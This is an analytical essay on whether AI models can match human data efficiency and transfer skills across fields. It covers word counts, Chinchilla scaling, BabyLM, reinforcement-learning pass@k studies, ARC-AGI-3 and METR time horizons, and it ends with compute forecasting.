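His figure for people is reasonable. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from recordings of young children to estimate that they hear between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words by college age.

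The figure for machines is less certain, because many companies do not publish it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong forum post that defends present methods, gives published figures of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At 1.3 tokens per word, a person's 200 million words are 260 million tokens, so these models used about 57,000 to 154,000 times as much language as a person. A millionfold gap would require 260 trillion tokens, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all public human text.

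These ratios compare what each learner received, which may differ from what it needed to reach a given skill. The models also learned law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 200 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, using a test in which a model must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. A model with 160 million parameters went from chance to 74% after about 300 billion tokens, which is about 2,300 times the language a child receives by age 13. One with 410 million parameters reached 81%. The paper treats the comparison as illustrative, since children also see, touch and talk.

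### Twenty hours of driving

Patel also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if one counts the 16 years of life before that, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

The LessWrong post reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and that Tesla customers have driven 10 billion using its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is about 7 million and 330 million hours. A person is awake for about 93,000 hours in 16 years, so the totals are roughly 70 times that for Waymo and 3,600 times for Tesla. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo simulates. Distance driven is also a poor measure of the data a system needed, because the cars kept adding miles after the systems could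 drive, and both companies want their systems to be much safer than a new driver.

The post offers network size as another explanation for the gap. A small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance, and the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has over 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells).

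Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a fair comparison leaves a gap between machines and people. He said no known general algorithm could spend 18 years playing games, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive with 30 hours in a car. If one existed, he argued, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did. The post's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but thought such a system might also be too big for a car.

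### What evolution can pass on

Evolution cannot have handed down anything like the parameters of a trained network, because the genome is too small to hold them. Patel makes this point in reply to the suggestion that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion base pairs need only 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes in total. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much.

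But evolution could have handed down a good way of learning, which takes up much less space than knowledge itself. In the example of the AIXI prediction bound, about 980 bits of the right advance knowledge cut the limit on a learner's total error about fiftyfold. Knowledge can also be compact. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* gives its estimate in its title, and the genome could hold 500 times that amount.

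Patel accepts a version of this, suggesting that evolution found good settings and training goals for the brain, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. That would help explain why people learn efficiently, but developers would still have to find something equivalent for machines.

Patel adds that evolution does not explain why a model needs so much data for each new skill once pretraining is over. An educated person can learn a new programming language without being taught by a hundred professors. To teach a model each new skill, he says, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules, even for work as ordinary as turning old documents into polished Word files.

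A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, described in the LessWrong post, shows how much people rely on prior knowledge when they start a new game. The researchers changed a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like themselves. When they disguised the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment cannot separate the knowledge players inherited from what they had learned.

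### Sights and sounds

Counting words leaves out most of what children take in. The LessWrong post estimates how much information reaches the brain through the eyes by age 12:

- The optic nerve of one eye has about 1 million fibres, and each carries about 10 bits per second.
- The second eye sees nearly the same scene, so it adds only about 20%.
- A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in 12 years.

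The child's total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The largest published training text, at 40 trillion tokens and about 4 bits per token, contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

This estimate is very uncertain, because one moment of vision is much like the next and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the visual signal is new information. Patel thinks sensory experience amounts to only tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, thousands of times less than the post's figure would imply.

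Patel's main reply is that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else despite receiving much less sensory data. Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on the post and estimates that vision accounts for over 99% of sensory input. If so, by the post's method, a child blind from birth receives less than a sixth as much information as the largest text collection contains. Neither cites a study, but the basic observation is hard to dispute, and it makes the volume of visual data an unlikely explanation for human intelligence.

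The example of blind children does not show that sensory experience is unimportant, because they still hear, touch, move and learn what happens when they act. This may teach them more per bit than passively watching video. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because a deaf child with signing parents may receive as much language as a hearing child.

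### Why a larger model is not enough

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so if one synapse is worth one parameter, a model 20 times larger might seem likely to learn as efficiently as a person. He answers with the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

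loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a is the loss due to limited model size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The calculation of how much data an infinitely large model would save has four steps:

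1. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its compute, so making it 1% larger and giving it 1% less data leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when a × (size error) = b × (data error).
2. The size error is therefore 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data error, and the two together are 1.82 times the data error.
3. If N grows without limit, the size error disappears. The data error can then rise to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss.
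4. The data error is proportional to D^(−0.28), so D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

In general, the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would still need about 2.3 trillion, or 9,000 times as much as a person. If the model were only 20 times larger, like the brain in Patel's comparison, the saving would be about 4.5-fold. The exact exponents matter little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to different text and found both exponents to be 0.353, which gives a saving of about 7-fold.

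The starting point matters much more. Companies often train a small model on a lot of text because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that such models can get up to 100 times more training than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Suppose a model has a tenth of the compute-optimal number of parameters and ten times the text. Its size error is about 3.4 times its data error, and unlimited size would reduce the text it needs about 200-fold. That would cut 20 trillion tokens to 100 billion, which is still nearly 400 times what a person receives. Patel's conclusion still holds, but his tenfold limit understates how much size could help such models.

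### How another method could escape the formula

According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. An infinitely large model is far outside that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew.

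The exponents also describe one type of network trained in one way, usually with a single pass through fresh text. Another method could have a different b. If b were 0.5, cutting the data error to a tenth would take 100 times as much data instead of about 3,700 times. The calculation is therefore evidence that enlarging present models won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what a better learning method could do. Patel draws the same conclusion, saying that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

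Readers on Patel's website, Dwarkesh, also objected that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal loss is a strange standard for comparing the two. They added that a small fall in loss might make a model much better at learning new tasks. Both points are fair, because the formula cannot measure the gap between people and machines or rule out a sudden improvement in how larger models learn. But the formula still weakens the claim that known scaling laws predict human-level efficiency.

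### Training on a child's share of language

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced BabyLM, a competition to see how much a model can learn from roughly as much language as a child receives. In two tracks, entrants trained models on a supplied collection of either 10 million or 100 million words. A third track limited only the amount of text and also allowed images and other data. The organisers tested the models on grammar and language understanding. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first collections was of a kind children might plausibly encounter.

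*Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising improvements came from changes to the network's design and training objective. Entries that arranged the text from easy to hard gained little. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that in later rounds, no entry that used images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry that learned through interaction beat the best text-only entries. Children learn from conversation and from what they see, so these results suggest that researchers do not yet know how to make models benefit from such experience at this scale.

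Using real recordings does not remove the problem either. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found that children make increasingly efficient use of the language they hear, whereas models get constant proportional returns from additional data, even when trained on speech addressed to children. If this is right, people are efficient partly because they get better at learning as they go.

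### Using more compute to save data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues note that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both eventually make the model memorise its training text and predict new text less well. In their tests, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

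They improved on this in two main ways. First, they made weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. With this change, larger models kept getting better, and the size error fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in the Chinchilla formula. Second, they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

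They used these runs to estimate the best loss each approach could reach with unlimited compute, which was 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size and 3.27 for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. These limits are extrapolations, but much of the benefit is available in practice, since a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

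Rewriting the data also helps. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models trained on 200 million real tokens plus generated rewordings of them did as well as if they had 1.48 times as much real data. More elaborate rewriting raised this to 1.80 times. The gains from both kinds of rewriting added to those from ensembling.

The largest saving reported in 2026 comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text in three stages:

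1. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and saved a copy of the model at the end of every cycle. This produced many different models for much less compute than training each from the start.
2. In most cycles, the model also learned from the predictions of the copy saved before it, so later copies improved.
3. They averaged the copies' predictions and gave more weight to those that helped most on text none of them had seen.

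After 960 passes through the text, a method developed by Q Labs matched a standard baseline trained on about 12.9 times as much data. Measured by accuracy on three question-answering tests, the data saving was about 16-fold. Q Labs reported these figures itself. The 960 passes took about 10²¹ FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much computation as one pass.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026), which also used 100 million tokens, showed how to divide compute between larger models, more passes over the data and more ensemble members. With an earlier recipe, the loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the scaling law predicted that more compute would make it worse. With the new recipe, the loss kept falling and was below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Lowering the loss from 3.35 to 3.20 reduces the model's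 uncertainty from that of choosing among 28.5 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among 24.5.

These experiments show that developers could have got more from their data, and that they didn't partly because more data used to be easy to find. But a 13-fold saving is small compared with a gap of about 100,000-fold. Closing the gap would take four or five independent improvements of that size, with their effects multiplied together. The models are also far from human ability. The best version of q0 answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science where guessing gives about 25%.

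Patel and Han found a similar imbalance in recent progress. They combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. This fits Patel's view that data has driven much of the improvement. However, Patel and Han note that better models have made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

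### When the gap matters

The extra data machines need matters little for common tasks they can practise in advance, since a company can spread the training cost over many uses. It matters much more when practice is expensive or rare. For example, if a person becomes competent after 100 cases, a machine that needs 10,000 times as many would need a million.

- If each case is a programming exercise that costs 10 cents to run and check, the training costs $100,000.
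- If each case is a field trial that costs $5,000, it costs $5 billion, and each trial takes a growing season.
- If each case is a patient with a disease that affects 500 people a year, the machine has to wait 2,000 years, whatever the budget.

Simulators help least in new situations, such as a new disease or a market that has just changed, because nobody yet understands them well enough to simulate them.

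In-context learning helps models handle some new situations. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading its documentation once. By this measure, models can look about as efficient as people. The gap is probably larger for skills that take practice, such as judging which experiments are worth running, because documentation seldom covers them.

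The post argues that machines could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people and still automate jobs quickly. People would keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can train a model for it. Patel largely agrees about common office tasks, but thinks many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

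According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. This plan is not circular, because an inefficient learner might discover an efficient method if it gets enough practice at research. Small experiments on 100 million tokens are cheap and easy to score, so they suit a learner that needs a lot of practice. Testing whether a method works in the largest training runs is much harder to practise, since each attempt can take months and be very expensive.

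### What would show the gap closing

The clearest sign would be a model that starts from random parameters, trains on no more than 200 million words, and matches an ordinary adult on tests of understanding as well as grammar. It could use any amount of compute and any design, and a second version of the test could add video and touch. Synthetic text should be allowed only if the model itself produced it from the same 200 million words, because text from a larger model would bring in information from that model's training data.

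Commercially, how quickly a pretrained model can learn new work compared with an experienced person would matter more than how much data it was trained on. Researchers could choose a task that did not exist when the model was trained, give the model and the person the same instructions and number of practice attempts, and test them again a month later without their notes. They should use many unrelated tasks so that a developer cannot prepare for them.

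Driving is a similar test. In reply to Byrnes, the LessWrong post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a successor to the Atari agent EfficientZero, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours, so even if the system succeeded, it would still need far more driving experience than a teenager unless it were first trained more generally.

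Smaller experiments could show progress sooner if researchers repeated the work on limited data with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens and checked whether the saving in data grew. Kim and colleagues predict that their saving will persist with more data, but a constant fivefold saving would leave most of the gap. A saving that rose steadily with scale would mean the new method had a better data exponent. Companies that pay experts for training examples could also provide evidence. If they needed ten experts to teach a model a new profession instead of hundreds, with no loss of quality, their models would probably be learning more from each example.

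## Whether trained skill carries over to untrained tasks

A model can need far more data than a person does and still become generally capable, if what it learns in one field helps it in others. Companies could then train it on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and expect it to cope with farming or politics. If skills do not carry over, every field needs its own training data, including fields where data are very hard to collect.

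In experiments on small models, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It sometimes combines them into new ones, but most of the gain disappears outside the training environment. The largest models have improved very quickly on unfamiliar tasks, though the public evidence does not show how much of this came from practice on similar tasks.

### Success in any of k attempts

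Many of these experiments use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

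| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does nearly three times as well as the base model with one attempt, but the base model does far better with 100 attempts because it occasionally solves a problem that the trained model no longer solves.

### What base models can already do

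Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same results.

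A model that makes hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Two smaller checks in 2026 had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The developers therefore cancelled a longer training run.

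Reinforcement learning is still useful even if it only makes existing abilities more reliable, because someone who asks a question usually wants one right answer and has no way to pick it out of 128 answers. But the result counts against the view that this training will produce abilities that pretraining did not provide.

### ProRL and longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. The training penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model, which they periodically replaced with a more recent version. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed even after many attempts.

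Four of the people behind ProRL later helped test it more broadly. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the base model and ProRL's second version up to thousands of attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Chance can put a rarely solved question in either group, but it would not produce such a lopsided result.

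ProRL's effect depends on the task. On one graph-colouring task, it raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the models with and without ProRL both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, the success rate with one attempt was 28% with ProRL and 4% without it, but with 1,024 attempts it was 30% with ProRL and 40% without it. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model did better at every number of attempts tested.

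In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected high-school mathematics problems that small models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. ProRL's base model had failed 115 of them. The first version of ProRL solved 9 of these and the second 11, again with 1,024 attempts per problem. Another model, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 of the 99 problems its base model had failed.

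Even these modest gains may be overestimated. A base model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 1,024 times in a row about 60% of the time. If it then tried another 1,024 times, it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once without any training.

Training on examples from a stronger model helps much more. In the same study, models trained on long worked solutions from a more capable model solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed, although the training setups differed in other ways. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) achieved a gain with very few examples. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, gave it worked solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256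 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem without some initial successes. A few worked examples can supply these, but the examples have to come from someone who can already solve the problem, so they don't help with problems no one can solve yet.

### How practice can produce new procedures

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new when nobody knows exactly what a model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its fixed rules let the model replace one string of letters with another, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a".

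Pretraining showed the model only one replacement at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to shorten a long string to a particular letter, and it received a reward only if it ended with that letter. It had a limit of 256 tokens, so the harder problems required shortcuts. One valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a" by combining the two rules above.

The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had discovered valid shortcuts and reused them in later problems. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts learned faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it also copied invalid steps from solutions that happened to end correctly.

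Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter language model that learned to simplify logic circuits. Its shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a type of circuit it had never had to simplify that way during training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, at least from steps the model can already perform.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconciles many of the findings by proposing that gains on single steps compound over a whole task. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the task in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 0.7⁵ = 17% of attempts. The researchers trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar kinds of algebra, then tested them on problems with two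 to five operations. Success on these problems closely followed the success rates of the separate operations, although training made the models worse at some of them.

Wang and colleagues count the improvement from 0.24% to 17% as a new capability. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether the ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the researcher allows.

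The difference matters more for longer tasks. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 29 billion attempts to one in 1,250. Reinforcement learning can then find successes to learn from. So even if training only makes familiar steps more reliable, it can make an infeasible task feasible. It helps much less in a field whose basic steps the model has never practised.

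### From one field to another

Results on transfer between fields are less encouraging. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of four fields, including science, logic and puzzles, and compares the results. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever field it trained on, but its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on those fields.

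The model may already have known the mathematics and needed only to learn how to set out a solution and finish with a clear answer. That would explain the mathematics result more simply than broad transfer does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports this explanation, since most of the early gain in its experiments came from better formatting. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

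Whether trained skill carries over also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training strengthens whichever strategies worked on the training problems, which hurts performance when a new task needs a different strategy. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

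Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest tests for agents in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. The table shows the change in its score, in percentage points.

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (a simulated shopping website) | +72.6 | +6.3 |
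| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft (making items in a text version of Minecraft) | +59.4 | −0.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks described in text) | +78.6 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI (moving around a simple grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 |

On average, the model gained 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3 points elsewhere. A model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points where it trained and 3 elsewhere. After it trained in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 29% to 10%.

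Skills carried over much better within an environment. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on the hard ones rose from 17% to 78%. The model had presumably learned how the website works, which helps with any purchase there but not with moving around a grid.

These were small models, each trained in a single environment, whereas the leading companies train much larger models in thousands of environments. Variety may help a model learn habits that are useful everywhere, such as checking whether an action worked. The kind of environment may also matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two features that help skills carry over: rich information about the current situation and a need for complex planning.

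### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. The test places a system in small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%, according to a revised version of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

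ARC Prize also reported a 99.9% score for Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back to the game. The 62.7% result used ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for every company's model. The 99.9% result used a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

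The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%. But the higher score suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games with better support for using its earlier experience. Its parameters were presumably the same in both tests, so this is mostly evidence about in-context learning.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months refutes any claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar interactive tasks, but it does not show where the skill came from. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, so a company can't train on the answers, but it can build thousands of games in the same style. ARC Prize reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training puzzles for an earlier ARC test to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested.

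OpenAI does not appear to have said how much of Astra's training used games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If little or none of it did, the score is strong evidence of transfer. If much of it did, the score shows that practice on many games helps with new games of the same kind, much as practice on easy WebShop tasks helped with hard ones. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

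### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's latest major entry, from May 2026, is "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

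METR has published serious doubts about the exact numbers. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. It does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

Even exact figures would show little about transfer, because most of METR's tasks involve software, which companies train their models on heavily. Longer horizons can also come from greater reliability alone. If a model has the same chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in every hour of work, raising that chance from 82% to 94% extends its horizon from about 3.5 hours to about 11. A model could improve this way without becoming better at anything outside software.

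### Whether a task can be repeated

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models learn some checkable skills much faster than others because some tasks are also "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task at once in a simulator that always starts from the same point. On other tasks, a model that needs a lot of experience cannot get enough.

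Coding fits his argument well, but it has advantages besides repeatability. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) points out that error messages often identify the faulty line, that the same patterns are useful in many programs, and that models can learn from millions of existing programs. Zhao thinks this detailed information matters more than the pass-or-fail reward, which doesn't show where a program went wrong. So progress in coding does not prove that repeatability was decisive.

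Computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications, is a somewhat better test of the two explanations, because success is often easy to check but real websites block mass practice. The WebShop result supports Patel, because a small model's score rose from 15% to 88% once it could practise on a simulated shop. But the skill hardly carried over to the other environments, so companies may need to build simulations of many different applications. Patel also attributes the slow progress in computer use to pretraining including less visual data and to video quickly filling the models' context.

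Experience is even scarcer for robots. Vedder notes there is no equivalent of the internet from which robots can learn basic skills. Developers therefore train them on recordings of people and of remotely controlled robots, and on corrections people make when a robot errs. He doubts this can make robots reliable, because people would have to repeat the process for every new task. He expects reinforcement learning to work once developers can build accurate simulators from recordings of real places.

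There is some evidence of transfer in robotics. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks it was not trained on, which he attributes to pretraining on first-person video and recordings of remotely controlled robots. A model can therefore acquire some physical skill without millions of repeatable attempts. This limits Patel's argument, although basic tasks are much easier than reliable work in an unfamiliar home.

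His argument is strongest for work such as building a company, where results take years and nobody can repeat the same situation. Suppose a new strategy raises a start-up's chance of success from 10% to 12%. To detect this reliably, a researcher would need to observe nearly 4,000 companies using each strategy. That might take an afternoon in a simulator, but with real companies the market would change before the results came in.

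Patel calls it an open empirical question whether general skills will carry over to such work, and asks whether raising spending on training environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would be enough. The experiments on small models give some reason for doubt, but none comes close to that scale.

### Learning on the job

As a remedy, Patel proposes continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters while people use it. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to running its models for users, and he considers it a waste that the models learn almost nothing from this use. It shows which tasks people need done, how particular organisations operate and which mistakes the models tend to make.

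Saving all this experience as text would be impractical. If a million copies of a model each handle 50,000 tokens a day, they produce 50 billion tokens daily, far more than any model can process before each task. Patel thinks the model has to compress the experience into its parameters, which may also help it learn general patterns.

Continual learning would make transfer between fields less important, because the model would get training data from the field where it works. It could help even a slow learner. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn to handle a certain kind of invoice. It would have enough after a day if 10,000 customers each sent one, but it would need about 27 years if only one company used that kind of invoice and sent one a day. Rare work therefore still requires either transfer or much more efficient learning.

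Each update may also damage skills the model already has, as happened to some extent in ProRL. But when Xi and colleagues trained models in several environments one after another, the models learned the new environments and forgot very little about the earlier ones. Those environments were few, however, and had clear rewards. In ordinary work, a customer may accept a wrong answer without noticing, and the model could learn to repeat the mistake. Many companies will also refuse to let a shared model learn from their confidential data.

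These problems may be solvable, and Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that an agent has to keep learning in any case. But no good public evidence yet shows that a large model can learn this way for months, across varied work, without losing other skills.

### A test of transfer

Researchers could compare how much a model improves at a task through training on other tasks with how much it improves through training on the task itself:

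transfer ratio = gain from training on other tasks / gain from training on the task itself

In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in WebShop raised the smaller model's AlfWorld score by 9.9 points, while training in AlfWorld raised it by 78.6, a transfer ratio of about 0.13.

A larger experiment could use 20 families of tasks, such as web shopping, circuit design and scheduling, with ten environments in each. Researchers would set aside five families and train copies of one large base model on one, five or fifteen of the others, using the same total number of rollouts for each copy. They would test every copy on the five held-out families, then train further copies directly on those five to measure the denominator of the ratio.

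If skills carry over, the ratio should rise towards 1 as the number of training families grows. If companies have to cover each field separately, it should stay low except where a training task closely resembles a test task. To rule out such resemblance, people who have not seen the training tasks should design the test families after training ends. Before testing, every model, including the base model, should get a little practice with the required answer format. The researchers should report both pass@1 and pass@1,024 to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones.

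The researchers should also include some work that is too slow to practise repeatedly, such as running a small shop for a year. Training models directly on such work would be impractical, so the researchers would have to compare them with inexperienced people doing the same job.

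## How much compute and algorithmic progress can be expected

Even if trained skill carries over poorly, a company could make up for it with far more training if it can get enough compute. A method that is infeasible today may become feasible in ten years, because chips get cheaper, companies spend more and researchers find algorithms that need less compute. Forecasts based on these trends date general intelligence from the late 2020s to the 2050s and later. These forecasts differ so much because no one knows how much compute is enough, and because small differences in yearly growth compound.

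### Turning a compute requirement into a date

The basic calculation is

years to wait = log(compute required / largest training run so far) / log(yearly growth)

If a method needs a million times as much compute as the largest training run so far, and the compute used in the largest run grows tenfold every year, a run will be large enough for the method in six years.

Better algorithms also shorten the wait. Forecasters therefore often track effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses three times as much compute as last year, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

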